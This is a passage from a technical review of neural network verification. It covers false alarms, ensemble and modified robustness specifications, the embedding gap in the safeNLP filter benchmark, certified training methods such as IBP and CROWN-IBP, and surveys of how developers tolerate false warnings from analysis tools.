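| CIFAR-10, wide | 0.03 | 925 | 45 | 4.9% |

The paper reports rates of 6.9 per cent for MNIST and 1.95 per cent for CIFAR-10, but these figures cover only the first row for each dataset. Pooling all the rows gives 5.7 per cent (190 of 3,320) for MNIST and 3.4 per cent (75 of 2,231) for CIFAR-10. Afzal and colleagues suggest that the rate is higher for MNIST because many digits resemble more than one label. That may be true, but the pooled difference is much smaller than the reported one, and the networks also differ in their training.

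The number of counterexamples that the ensemble accepted hardly changed between radii of 0.03 and 0.05, although a larger radius might be expected to produce more ambiguous images. The number of other counterexamples rose sharply, so the accepted share fell.

Afzal and colleagues then checked the ensemble's decisions by hand for the first network of each dataset, at radius 0.03.

| | Not a fault, by hand | A fault, by hand |
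|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ensemble accepts the label | 35 | 13 |
| MNIST, ensemble rejects the label | 44 | 603 |
| CIFAR-10, ensemble accepts the label | 8 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10, ensemble rejects the label | 27 | 576 |

By this check, 79 of the 695 MNIST counterexamples (11.4 per cent) were not faults. The paper gives 12.86 per cent, which must be a mistake, because it also gives the share of real faults as 88.63 per cent and the two should add up to 100. For CIFAR-10, 35 of the 615 counterexamples (5.7 per cent) were not faults.

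The ensemble therefore understated the problem. It identified fewer than half of the MNIST counterexamples that a person would reject, and fewer than a quarter of those for CIFAR-10. The manual figures also have a weakness, because the paper reports no measure of agreement between judges and many of the cases are inherently ambiguous.

### Accepting more than one label

Afzal and colleagues also changed the specification. Let E(x) be the set of labels that the ensemble accepts for the original image x. The network violates the modified specification only if, for some nearby image, it scores a label outside E(x) at least as high as every label in E(x). For example, if E(x) contains 4 and 9, the network may output either one for a nearby image, but an output of 8 is still a violation.

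They reran α,β-CROWN with this specification and again judged the counterexamples for the first MNIST network by hand. At radius 0.03, the share that were not faults fell from 11.4 to 3.2 per cent. That looks like a large improvement, but the number of alarms hardly changed:

| First MNIST network, radius 0.03 | Usual specification | Modified specification |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | 294 | 307 |
| Counterexample that is a fault | 616 | 660 |
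| Counterexample that is not a fault | 79 | 22 |
| Timeout | 4 | 4 |

There were 57 fewer rejected counterexamples but only 13 more proofs. The other 44 cases became real faults. So for most of these images, the verifier had first found an ambiguous example, and when the new specification ruled that out, it found a clear error nearby. The network did have a fault near each of those images, although the original counterexample was poor evidence of it.

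On this network, the modified specification raised the share of images with a proof only from 29.6 to 30.9 per cent. At radius 0.05, it reduced the number of counterexamples from 881 to 874. These small changes weaken the paper's conclusion that verifiers fail to declare a model trustworthy when experts would trust it. The modified specification mainly gave developers better examples to look at, which is useful but different from clearing alarms.

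The ensemble can also accept real faults. In the manual check of the first experiment, 13 of the 48 MNIST counterexamples that the ensemble accepted were faults, as were 4 of the 12 for CIFAR-10. The verifier had searched for inputs that fool one particular network, but enough of the other classifiers made the same mistake for the ensemble to accept it. Classifiers trained on the same data can learn the same errors, so adding more of them might not help. The ensemble missed only about 2 per cent of all the real faults for MNIST and under 1 per cent for CIFAR-10, which may be tolerable for some uses of a classifier but not for others.

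The modified specification also has a weakness, because it sets the accepted labels based only on the original image. Suppose the original could be a 4 or a 9, and a small change makes it unmistakably a 4. The specification still permits the network to label it a 9, which is now wrong. If the original is clearly a 0 and the altered image looks like a 6, labeling it a 6 still counts as a violation. Some of the 22 remaining rejected counterexamples may be of this kind.

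An earlier proposal called affinity robustness relies on an expert instead of an ensemble. The expert lists in advance which groups of labels may be confused. For some number k, the network's k highest-scoring labels must stay the same for all nearby images and belong to one of those groups. This avoids copying the errors of other classifiers, but the expert has to write the list, and a list that allows too many confusions would also let faults pass the check.

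### Boxes with few sentences in them

Every point in the allowed set for a digit classifier is at least an image, but with text, most points may correspond to nothing a person could write. A sentence classifier usually works on an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from the sentence. Many lists of numbers are not the embedding of any sentence, a mismatch that Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) call the embedding gap in *NLP Verification*.

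Their method produced the safeNLP benchmark used in the verification contests. Its two classifiers are meant to filter messages before they reach a chatbot. One recognises questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, and the other recognises medical queries. According to Kaulen and colleagues, each specification starts from one sentence that the filter should catch, such as "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?" A program produces variants with typing errors and missing or reordered words, and the language model Vicuna adds paraphrases. Each variant becomes a list of 30 numbers. The specification requires the filter to catch every point in the smallest box that contains all these lists.

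Ladner and colleagues report contest results that include counterexamples to 662 of the 1,080 safeNLP specifications. Each counterexample is a list of 30 numbers, and nobody can invert the embedding to find a sentence that produces it, if one exists. The results therefore don't show how many of the 662 violations a user could trigger by typing something.

Casadio and colleagues generated 144,500 variants of the questions about machine identity and 11,209 variants of the medical queries, and counted how many fell inside the boxes. The count measures how many sentences the boxes cover, not how much of each box is empty.

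Very small cubes raised few alarms but contained few of the variant sentences. ERAN, a verifier based on relaxation, proved safe 88.67 per cent of the cubes that extend 0.005 in each direction around an identity question, and 97.86 per cent of those around a medical query. These cubes contained 1.95 per cent of the identity variants and 0.09 per cent of the medical variants (10 sentences). A developer who looked only at the share of cubes proved safe would choose these, although they guarantee little about sentences the filter has not seen.

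Cubes ten times as wide contained 38 and 28 per cent of the variants, but verifiers could prove far fewer of these cubes. Casadio and colleagues used both ERAN and the complete verifier Marabou to compare the cubes with boxes fitted around actual variants. The results help distinguish alarms caused by the bounds from those caused by the specification.

| Share proved | Cubes extending 0.05 | Boxes fitted to variants |
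|---|---|---|
| Identity questions, ERAN | 0.00% | 1.80% |
| Identity questions, Marabou | 1.79% | 11.69% |
| Medical queries, ERAN | 5.00% | 50.09% |
| Medical queries, Marabou | 37.96% | 61.57% |

Replacing ERAN with Marabou improves the analysis without changing the specification, whereas replacing the cubes with fitted boxes changes the specification itself. For the identity questions, either change alone added less than 2 percentage points, but both together added almost 12. For the medical queries, keeping ERAN and switching to fitted boxes helped more than keeping the cubes and switching to Marabou.

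The fitted boxes achieved this even though they were larger on average than the cubes, with 28 per cent more volume for the identity questions and about 200 times as much for the medical queries. They also contained at least as many of the test variants, 48 per cent for the identity questions and 29 per cent for the medical queries. The comparison probably favours the fitted boxes, because some of the test variants came from the same rewriting rules as the boxes, but it still shows that a better-placed input set can remove alarms without covering fewer sentences.

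Casadio and colleagues also drew a single box around all the identity questions and trimmed it to exclude other sentences in the dataset. This box had about 2 × 10¹⁶ times the combined volume of the fitted boxes but contained 51 per cent of the variants, compared with 48 per cent for the fitted boxes. Nearly all of the extra space appears to be irrelevant to the filter's job, although a finite sample of sentences cannot prove that a region contains none. ERAN could not prove the specification for this box.

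### Sentences with the wrong label

A box can also contain real sentences for which the specification requires the wrong answer. Vicuna turned "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" into "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the chatbot is human. If a box includes the second sentence, a filter that correctly ignores it violates the specification, so, as Casadio and colleagues point out, a verifier can never prove that the filter meets the specification on that box.

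Two annotators checked a sample of the variants. Of 50 Vicuna paraphrases in the identity dataset, they judged that 10 and 12 respectively no longer deserved their label. For simple edits such as typing errors, they judged only 1 per cent and 5 per cent wrong. They often disagreed about which variants were wrong, with an agreement score of only 0.29, where 1 would be perfect. So for some sentences there may be no settled expert opinion against which to judge a counterexample.

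Wrong labels can also make a proof misleading. If a verifier proves that the filter catches everything in a box that contains an innocent sentence, it has proved that the filter will wrongly catch that sentence. Casadio and colleagues looked for sentences from the opposite class inside the proved boxes. They found them in at most 3 of the 3,400 boxes for identity questions and in none of the medical ones. The test used variants of sentences from the opposite class, so it would not have counted a paraphrase like the one above, which started in the right class and lost its meaning when reworded.

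Removing poor paraphrases before drawing the boxes helped a little. Casadio and colleagues dropped every variant whose embedding differed too much in direction from the original's. The share of identity boxes that Marabou proved rose from 15.92 to 21.89 per cent, and the share of variants inside proved boxes from 19.00 to 21.65 per cent. They also retrained the classifier on the new boxes, so the better specification may not account for the whole gain.

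### Images that no camera takes

A controller that steers by camera has a similar problem. Even a small 96 × 96 greyscale image gives it 9,216 inputs, and most combinations of pixel values look like static. An engineer would like to allow only images the camera could take, but *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes there is no established way to describe that set mathematically.

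One solution is to train a second network to imitate the camera. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) did this for an aircraft taxiing along a runway. A generator produced runway images from the aircraft's position and heading and a few "latent" numbers that represent other variation in the scene. Joining the generator to the controller gave a single network with only a few inputs. The verifier could then prove that, for images the generator can produce, the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway from a large region of starting states.

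The latent numbers can reintroduce impossible images. They have no physical meaning, so nobody knows which values correspond to real scenes, and the verifier has to allow a wide range of them at every time step. In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that the resulting set of images is far larger than the set the camera produces. They trained an alternative that computes the image from the physical state alone, and compared the two on four simulated control tasks.

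In one task, a cart has to keep a pole from tilting more than 12 degrees, or 0.209 radians, over 20 time steps. The verifier computes a lower and an upper bound on the safety margin, which is the smallest gap between the pole's angle and the limit. It proves safety if the lower bound is at least zero. The two bounds were on average 0.963 apart with latent numbers and 0.014 apart without them.

The pole starts at an angle of at least 0.06, so the margin cannot exceed about 0.15, and an interval 0.963 wide must reach far below zero. The widths varied little across the ten starting regions, so the verifier could not have proved any of them safe with the latent numbers included, even those that Geng and colleagues had placed where the pole stays within its limit. In the other three tasks, the latent numbers made the intervals 1.9 to 3.8 times as wide.

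Impossible images are probably only part of the cause. Adding inputs also makes a verifier's bounds looser, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. An exact verifier might have proved some of these regions safe even with the latent numbers.

Removing the latent numbers also has a drawback. The proofs apply to the imitation camera, and Geng and colleagues checked its resemblance to the real one only by testing. In three of the tasks, simulated paths with the two cameras differed by less than 1 per cent of the range of possible states. In the fourth, where a car brakes behind a stopped vehicle, the difference was 4.45 per cent. Geng and colleagues also expect the model to perform poorly with cluttered backgrounds and large changes in lighting. If a braking controller failed only in low sun, and the imitation camera could not reproduce that lighting, the verifier would raise no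 alarm.

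## Training networks that raise fewer false alarms

Besides tightening the analysis or improving the specification, developers can change the network itself so that the verifier's bounds on it are tight. Certified training does this by including the verifier's bound in the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce. Networks trained this way raise far fewer false alarms, but they misclassify ordinary images more often.

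### Putting the bound into the loss

Ordinary training lowers a loss L(f(x), y), which is small when the network f gives the correct label y a high score on the input x. Training for robustness would ideally lower the worst loss over all allowed inputs, but computing that is as hard as verification. Adversarial training instead uses the loss at an input found by a PGD attack. That loss is never higher than the worst loss, so it can become small while the worst loss is still large. Certified training uses an upper bound on the worst loss, so if the bound is small, the worst loss must be small.

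The bound usually comes from interval arithmetic, which this literature calls interval bound propagation (IBP). According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), IBP is at the core of all the recent leading methods. One training step works like this:

1. Describe the allowed inputs as a box with centre μ and radius r.
2. At each linear layer, with weights W and biases B, compute the new centre Wμ + B and the new radius |W|r, where |W| is W with all minus signs removed.
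3. At each ReLU layer, apply the ReLU to both ends of every interval.
4. At the output, compute a lower bound m on the margin by which the correct label's score exceeds each other label's.
5. Compute the loss as if the margins were equal to these lower bounds, and adjust the weights to reduce it.

With two labels, the usual loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)). A bound of m = −1 gives a loss of 1.31, and m = 2 gives 0.13. Any loss below 0.69 means m is positive, so the verifier has proved the input robust.

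The worked network shows why this can reduce accuracy. Its interval upper bound is 1, and the specification requires y ≤ 0.6. Suppose training can change only the weight v on the first ReLU, so that y = v·max(0, x) − max(0, x − 0.5). The interval bound is then v, and the proof succeeds once training lowers v to 0.6. This also lowers the true maximum of y from 0.5 to 0.3, even though the original network already met the specification.

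IBP bounds are very loose early in training. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, report that training on them alone often diverges. The standard remedy, from 2018, is to minimise

κ·L(f(x), y) + (1 − κ)·L(−m, y),

where the second term is the loss computed from the bounds. The weight κ starts at 1 and falls to 0, while the radius of the input box grows from zero to its final size. Zhang and colleagues added a tighter bound for the early stages. Their method, CROWN-IBP, uses intervals for the hidden layers and CROWN's linear bounds for the output, and then shifts gradually to pure IBP. For CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, it reduced the share of images without a proof from 55.88 to 46.03 per cent.

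### Mixing bounds with attacks

Later methods combine the IBP bound with an attack. SABR, introduced in *Certified Training* (2022), runs a PGD attack and then computes IBP bounds for only a small box around the point it finds. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the IBP loss (weight α) and the attack loss (weight 1 − α). CC-IBP averages the margins and then computes the loss.

Suppose there are two labels, the margin at the attacked input is 3, the IBP bound is −5, and α is 0.1. The loss is 5.01 under pure IBP training and 0.54 under MTL-IBP. CC-IBP takes a weighted average of the margin and the bound, 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 5 = 2.2, which gives a loss of 0.11. The mixed losses therefore push the network much less to flatten its output just because the interval bound is loose.

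The mixed loss can be lower than the true worst loss, so a small mixed loss no longer guarantees that the worst loss is small. The final certificates are still sound because a separate verifier checks the trained network, usually by branch and bound. Training only has to produce a network that the verifier can certify.

### The price in accuracy

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) compares certified and adversarial training on the same seven-layer architecture. The certified network, or student, trains with CC-IBP and learns to imitate the internal features of an adversarially trained teacher. Attack accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly both unaltered and under every attack in AutoAttack.

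| Images and radius | Training | Ordinary accuracy | Attack accuracy | Certified accuracy (first 500 images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Adversarial | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Certified | 81.55% | 70.71% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Certified | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Adversarial | 47.18% | 34.17% | 17.4% |
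| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Certified | 43.78% | 32.30% | 32.6% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64, 1/255 | Adversarial | 40.30% | 25.34% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64, 1/255 | Certified | 28.17% | 17.87% | 5.6% |

Attack accuracy minus certified accuracy is roughly the share of images that stay undecided. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, certified training reduced this difference from 72 percentage points to 6, but lowered ordinary accuracy by nearly 7 points. At 8/255, it reduced the difference from 42 points to 1, but lowered ordinary accuracy by 23 points.

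The last column covers only 500 images because branch and bound takes so long on the teachers. This small sample is why certified accuracy can exceed attack accuracy on TinyImageNet. It is also a poor guide for the ImageNet network, whose training method averaged 14.12 per cent certified accuracy in De Palma's main experiment.

Imitating the teacher reduced the ordinary accuracy lost through certified training. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, it raised CC-IBP's average ordinary accuracy from 79.83 to 81.59 per cent and its certified accuracy from 63.51 to 64.43 per cent. At 8/255, it raised ordinary accuracy by about one point and left certified accuracy almost unchanged.

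Some of the field's apparent progress comes from tuning. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) gave old and new methods the same tuning budget and compared the full range of trade-offs each could reach between ordinary and certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10, SABR and MTL-IBP were best at a perturbation size of 2/255. At 8/255, all the methods performed similarly, and plain IBP and CROWN-IBP were still among the best when ordinary accuracy had priority. Kaulen and colleagues also point out that researchers commonly tune these methods on the test set. Every method did worse when tuned on separate images instead, so published accuracies are probably somewhat too high.

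### Why the loosest bounds train best

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) found in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* that tighter bounds trained worse networks, even though tighter bounds should force less flattening. They trained the same MNIST network with several relaxations and certified the resulting networks at radius 0.3. They measured each relaxation's tightness on a normally trained network as the area under the curve of certified share against radius, so a larger number means a tighter relaxation.

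| Relaxation used in training | Tightness | Certified after training |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP, without the shift to IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| Zonotope (DeepZ) | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

Good networks also exist for the tighter relaxations. hBox is strictly tighter than IBP, so it can certify every input that IBP can, on any network. The best network for hBox must therefore do at least as well as the best one for IBP. Training with hBox still gave a worse result than training with IBP, so gradient descent failed to find the better weights.

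Jovanović and colleagues trace part of this failure to sudden jumps in the loss. CROWN's lower line for a ReLU switches from slope 0 to slope 1 once the input range extends further above zero than below it. In the worked network, the first ReLU's range is −1 to 1, exactly at the switching point. With slope 0, the lower bound on y is −0.5, but a tiny increase in the bias switches the slope to 1 and lowers the bound to almost −1. A gradient computed on one side of the jump contains no information about the other side.

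hBox has similar jumps, but the zonotope relaxation is not among those they identify as discontinuous. Their other explanation is sensitivity: with some relaxations, the bound depends on the weights in such a complicated way that small steps often lead to poor solutions. IBP's loss is continuous and much less sensitive. Zhang and colleagues had suggested a different cause, that linear relaxations restrict the network too much. In their experiment, the weights stopped growing and later shrank as the radius increased, while CROWN-IBP's weights kept growing. The two accounts are compatible, since shrinking weights could be where a difficult optimisation ends up.

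If tight relaxations train poorly because of the shape of their loss, smoothing the loss should help. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) takes this approach, and its results support that explanation. The problem with tight relaxations therefore arises in training rather than checking, and a developer who trains with interval bound propagation (IBP) can still use a much tighter verifier afterwards.

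### The same function, written differently

Certified training changes the function a network computes. The way a function is written also affects whether checking it raises an alarm, as the nested version of the worked network showed. In *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks*, Li and Nguyen used this effect to create test cases that are harder for verifiers but have the same answers as the originals. Their 2025 tool, ReluSplitter, was used to make one of the contest benchmarks.

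The rewriting relies on the fact that max(0, t) − max(0, −t) = t for every number t. Take a ReLU whose input z is always positive, and choose a number τ inside the range of z. The tool replaces max(0, z) with

max(0, max(0, z − τ) − max(0, τ − z) + τ),

which is the same function. In their example, z ranges from 3 to 7 and τ is 4.5. The original ReLU was always active and needed no approximation. The two new inner ReLUs have ranges of −1.5 to 2.5 and −2.5 to 1.5, so both are unstable. With triangle relaxations, the upper bound on their difference can now be too high by 0.94, where before there was no error at all.

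Li and Nguyen started from 350 contest cases that verifiers could solve within one or two minutes. They also made a control version of each network with the same added neurons but without the added instability. The table gives running times as multiples of the time for the original network.

| Benchmark | Verifier | Control, mean | Rewritten, mean | Rewritten, median | Rewritten, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
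| ACAS Xu | α,β-CROWN | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| ACAS Xu | Marabou | 1.3 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 57 |
| MNIST | α,β-CROWN | 1.1 | 12.6 | 1.1 | 150 |
| MNIST | nnenum | 1.6 | 7.5 | 4.7 | 55 |
| Oval21 (CIFAR-10) | NeuralSAT | 1.1 | 9.8 | 2.6 | 46 |
| ResNet (CIFAR-10) | α,β-CROWN | 4.1 | 7.2 | 1.1 | 186 |

The medians are much lower than the means because many cases were so easy that start-up took most of the time. α,β-CROWN's times on ACAS Xu hardly changed, perhaps because it can split the five inputs instead of the ReLUs. On the ResNet networks, the larger size alone accounted for about half of α,β-CROWN's average slowdown.

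The rewritten cases had three times the original time limit. Marabou still timed out on 13 of the 41 rewritten MNIST cases, α,β-CROWN on 3 and nnenum on 1, although all three had solved every original. NeuralSAT solved all 41. On the two CIFAR-10 benchmarks, Li and Nguyen reran 55 timed-out cases with a 20-minute limit, and only 7 were solved. If the specification holds, each such timeout is a false alarm caused entirely by the way the network is written.

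ReluSplitter preserves the original answer, so it is useful for tests only where that answer is already known. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* that most verification benchmarks lack known answers, and they generate new cases that have them.

### Checking with a different verifier

A network trained for one verifier can raise many false alarms when checked with another. Zhang and colleagues trained an MNIST network with IBP at radius 0.3. IBP failed to prove robustness for 10.68 per cent of the images, CROWN for 65.26 per cent, and an older linear relaxation for 97.77 per cent. At least 83 per cent of CROWN's alarms were therefore false, because IBP had proved those images robust. On normally trained networks, CROWN usually gives far tighter bounds than IBP.

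*Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Lyu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) explains the reversal. IBP encloses an unstable ReLU between two flat lines, one at zero and one at its highest output, and training adjusts the weights so that these lines give good bounds. CROWN's default rule often replaces the flat lower line with one of slope 1, which dips below zero. On an IBP-trained network, this can make the final bound much worse.

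They proved that CROWN is never looser than IBP if its lines are at least as tight as IBP's flat lines everywhere in the range. For an unstable ReLU, this means keeping the lower line at zero and using the triangle's sloping upper line. They tested this on a CIFAR-10 network trained with IBP, using a variant of CROWN that needs less computation. The variant proved none of the images robust with the default lines. With the corrected lines, it left 70.05 per cent unproved, compared with 70.10 per cent for IBP.

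The improvement over IBP was small because most neurons in the IBP-trained network were always inactive, so a tighter relaxation had little to improve. In a normally trained network, over 95 per cent of neurons were unstable. Lyu and colleagues suggest that having so many inactive neurons also limits what the network can learn, which may partly explain its lower accuracy.

A developer can easily detect this mismatch by running IBP on the same inputs and comparing the bounds before trusting a more elaborate verifier's alarms. If IBP's bound is tighter on many of them, the other verifier is using bad lines for that network. The developer can then count an input as certified if either verifier proves it. Kaulen and colleagues use such a cascade during tuning, running IBP, then CROWN-IBP, then CROWN. A verifier that optimises its slopes, such as α-CROWN, can also correct the bad lines itself.

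### Retraining or buying a stronger verifier

A stronger verifier can raise a fixed network's certified accuracy no higher than its attack accuracy. *Certified Training* reports that a CIFAR-10 network trained with CROWN-IBP at 2/255 had a certified accuracy of 54.0 per cent under IBP and an attack accuracy of 59.6 per cent. Branch and bound raised the certified accuracy to 58.2 per cent, three quarters of the possible gain. A network trained with SABR reached 62.6 per cent, more than any verifier could certify for the CROWN-IBP network. For most of the other networks in the paper's comparison, branch and bound hardly changed the result.

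However, a large gap doesn't guarantee that a stronger verifier will help. De Palma's adversarially trained network at 2/255 had a gap of 72 points, but branch and bound with up to ten minutes per image certified only 1.2 per cent. A developer who needs proofs for a network like that will probably have to retrain it.

Retraining makes little sense where current verifiers can already determine whether the network is safe, as they can for ACAS Xu. It may also be impossible if the developer lacks the training data or is not allowed to change the network. Retraining also changes the network's behaviour, so the developer has to repeat all other tests.

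Whether certified training is worthwhile depends on how much the user needs a guarantee. In De Palma's comparison, the adversarially trained networks were more accurate on all four benchmarks, both on unaltered images and under attack. They are the better choice for someone concerned only with attacks no stronger than AutoAttack. The certified networks are better only if stronger attacks might exist, or if a regulator or customer requires proof. At 2/255, losing 7 percentage points of accuracy on unaltered images to get proofs for nearly two thirds of the images could be reasonable for a safety-critical classifier. At 8/255, the certified network would misclassify 45 per cent of unaltered images, which would rule it out for most uses.

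After certified training, developers can also verify networks in much less time. Kaulen and colleagues cut the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and still found the same best trade-offs. The shorter limit reduced the total verification time for the MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 from 1,311 hours to 208. They recommend designing training methods for verifiers that need little compute, instead of using longer time limits to certify a few more images.

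## How developers respond to tools with many false alarms

Nobody appears to have published surveys of or interviews with people who use neural network verifiers. The closest evidence is a handful of accounts by engineers, mostly in aerospace, who verified their own networks. Software companies have run automatic checks on their code for decades, and researchers have documented much more about how programmers respond when too many of the warnings are wrong. Those studies apply to neural network verifiers only by analogy, and the analogy is weak in places.

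### Engineers who verified their own networks

*Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance* (Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues, 2024) describes work at Airbus on prototype networks that substitute for a slow engineering simulation. Each network takes 216 loads on an aircraft and predicts 81 stresses in its structure. The specification lets every load vary by 5 per cent. Predicted stresses above 10 normalised units may then change by at most 5 per cent, and smaller ones by at most 1 unit.

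The engineers ran a PGD attack on 1,000 test points, ran CROWN on the points the attack did not refute, and used an exact solver on those CROWN could not prove. For one network, the attack refuted 448 points, CROWN proved 529 and the exact solver proved the last 23. The three steps took 320 seconds in total, compared with 1,091 seconds for the exact solver alone.

Almost half of the test points violated the specification, which was a bigger problem than false alarms. No points stayed undecided. CROWN alone would have left 471 unproved, but only 23 of those (5 per cent) were false alarms. For a second, less trained network, the figure was 4 out of 446. Ducoffe and colleagues responded to the violations by starting to train for stability. They also asked whether the specification could be looser, and whether it needed to include the outputs that failed most often.

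Loosening a specification because the network fails it can amount to switching off the check. In this case, though, there is a technical reason to reconsider the rule. It lets a predicted stress of 10 move by 1 but a stress just above 10 move by only about 0.5, and the allowance does not return to 1 until the stress reaches 20. Most of the counterexamples involved stresses above 10, so this drop may account for some of them.

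Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025) also switched to a looser robustness test in *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm*. Their two small networks detect faults in reaction wheels, the spinning disks that turn a satellite, and grade each fault by urgency. The verifier Marabou resolved every query. Scaling the signal by more than 2 per cent often changed the networks' answer, but they were fairly robust when the researchers counted only changes between "fault" and "no fault". This change seems sensible because a missed fault matters more than a wrong grade.

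The same project gave up soundness at an earlier step. The networks read histograms that a Python program computes from the raw signal, and no available tool could bound all the program's possible outputs. Longuet and colleagues therefore disturbed each signal with noise ten times and drew a box around the resulting histograms. The box can miss histograms that real noise would produce and include some that no noise would. Marabou's proofs hold for the box, but they do not prove that the whole system tolerates the noise.

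Others give up formal proof more openly. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, a 2023 paper on aerospace certification, argues that formal verifiers are too slow and too limited for real aerospace models and favours black-box methods, which use only inputs and outputs. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Cofer (2023) proposes starting with networks small enough to verify, which take a few well-defined sensor inputs and no images. In one such case, Marabou raised a useful alarm by finding that a Boeing collision-avoidance network does not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance.

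Developers also face more mundane obstacles. *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, a 2024 experience report, describes substantial effort to install a verifier, connect it to the network and find enough computing power to run it, as well as difficulty deciding which region of inputs to verify. *Toward Practical Deductive Verification*, a 2025 survey of people who prove ordinary programs correct, similarly found that lack of expertise, poor usability and slow tools were obstacles.

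False alarms get little attention in these accounts compared with size limits, set-up and specifications. This may only be because engineers who found the alarms unbearable gave up before they had anything to publish.

### Reading a warning and reading a timeout

The tools programmers use are mostly static analysers, which examine code without running it and print warnings, for example that a line might write past the end of an array. Programmers call a mistaken warning a "false positive" or a "false alarm". "False warning" is a safer term, because many of these tools are not sound. A warning from such a tool does not mean that it tried and failed to prove the code safe, and code with no warnings may still contain errors.

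A warning gives a programmer a line of code to check, and often the path by which a bad value could reach it. For *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers and code reviewers at the Chinese technology company Tencent, who said that checking one warning takes about ten minutes.

An undecided robustness query may give a developer no information about the network's behaviour. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) ran software verifiers on neural network code with a 900-second limit. More than half of the inconclusive results came close to the time limit. Almost a third came within the first few seconds, which the paper attributes to verifiers rejecting the problem.

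Some verifiers can show the spurious counterexample that blocked the proof. But the network classifies that input correctly, so looking at it tells a person nothing about how the network handles nearby inputs. A programmer might be able to tell whether an alarm is false by reading the code, but a person can't do this by reading a network's weights, because no one wrote them with a purpose in mind.

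Troxell and colleagues offer a partial remedy. They describe each verification problem by a "difficulty profile", a set of measurements that includes the share of unstable neurons and the looseness of the interval bounds, and then look for the combinations that lead to timeouts. In their tests, the share of unstable neurons had little effect when another measurement, the effective dimension of the gradient, was small. Such a profile can help the person tuning the verifier choose whether to try tighter bounds or better splitting, but it is less useful to the person deciding whether to release the network.

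Even a genuine counterexample can be hard to use without an explanation. In *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (2023), 13 participants at the engineering company Bosch looked at the output of a model checker, a tool that searches a system's possible states for violations. Six said it made them confident they understood the inconsistency, and six said it did not. After they saw an explained version of the counterexample, all 13 said the explanation helped. The study measured their opinions, though, so it doesn't show whether they understood the counterexample correctly.

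Another difference is that a false warning about code takes up a person's time, while a false alarm from a quick network verifier may take only computer time. On ACAS Xu, for example, α,β-CROWN cleared all of SuperSimple's false alarms without anyone having to review them. The studies of programmers are therefore most relevant to the alarms that remain after automatic checking.

### How many false warnings programmers accept

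For *What Developers Want and Need from Program Analysis*, Christakis and Bird (2016) sent a survey to 2,000 randomly chosen developers at Microsoft and received 375 replies. They asked for the largest share of false warnings each developer would tolerate. Ninety per cent would accept a tool with 5 per cent false warnings, 47 per cent would accept 15 per cent, and 24 per cent would accept 20 per cent.

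Christakis and Bird advise tool designers to aim for no more than 15 to 20 per cent false alarms. That limit looks too generous on their own figures, because a rate of 15 per cent would already put off more than half of the respondents. They also report that the designers of Coverity, a commercial analyser, aim for less than 20 per cent in their stable checks. Coverity's designers typically choose printing fewer false warnings over finding more bugs when they can't do both.

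Google set a lower limit of 10 per cent for Tricorder, its internal analysis platform, but the two companies' limits are not directly comparable because Google counts false positives differently. It calls a warning an "effective" false positive if the developer who sees it takes no useful action. This includes correct warnings that nobody understands or cares about, but excludes mistaken ones that lead someone to tidy up the code.

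All these figures give false alarms as a share of warnings. SuperSimple's share exceeded 20 per cent on six of the eight contest benchmarks examined earlier. A programmer would presumably stop reading the output of a tool with such a rate. The rate may be acceptable for a network verifier if a stronger verifier, rather than a person, checks the output.

The survey answers also depend on how the question is put. "Misses too many issues" came near the bottom of the developers' list of complaints, while "too many false positives" came third, after unwanted default checks and bad warning messages. But when developers had to choose, 49.3 per cent preferred fewer false warnings and 50.7 per cent preferred to find more real bugs. These results are compatible because developers are annoyed by false warnings as soon as they appear but don't notice a missed bug until it causes a failure, and even then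 they may not think of the analyser.

The false-alarm rates that developers say they will accept may not predict their behaviour, either. At Tencent, 328 of the 433 warnings that Du and colleagues studied were false, or 76 per cent. They put the rate above 90 per cent when they included records they had discarded, for instance because part of the code was unavailable. Going by the Microsoft survey, hardly any developers would use this tool. But Tencent's developers have to review every warning before their code can be merged, and a second reviewer checks each warning they dismiss. Developers' tolerance for false alarms evidently depends a lot on whether they are allowed to stop using the tool.

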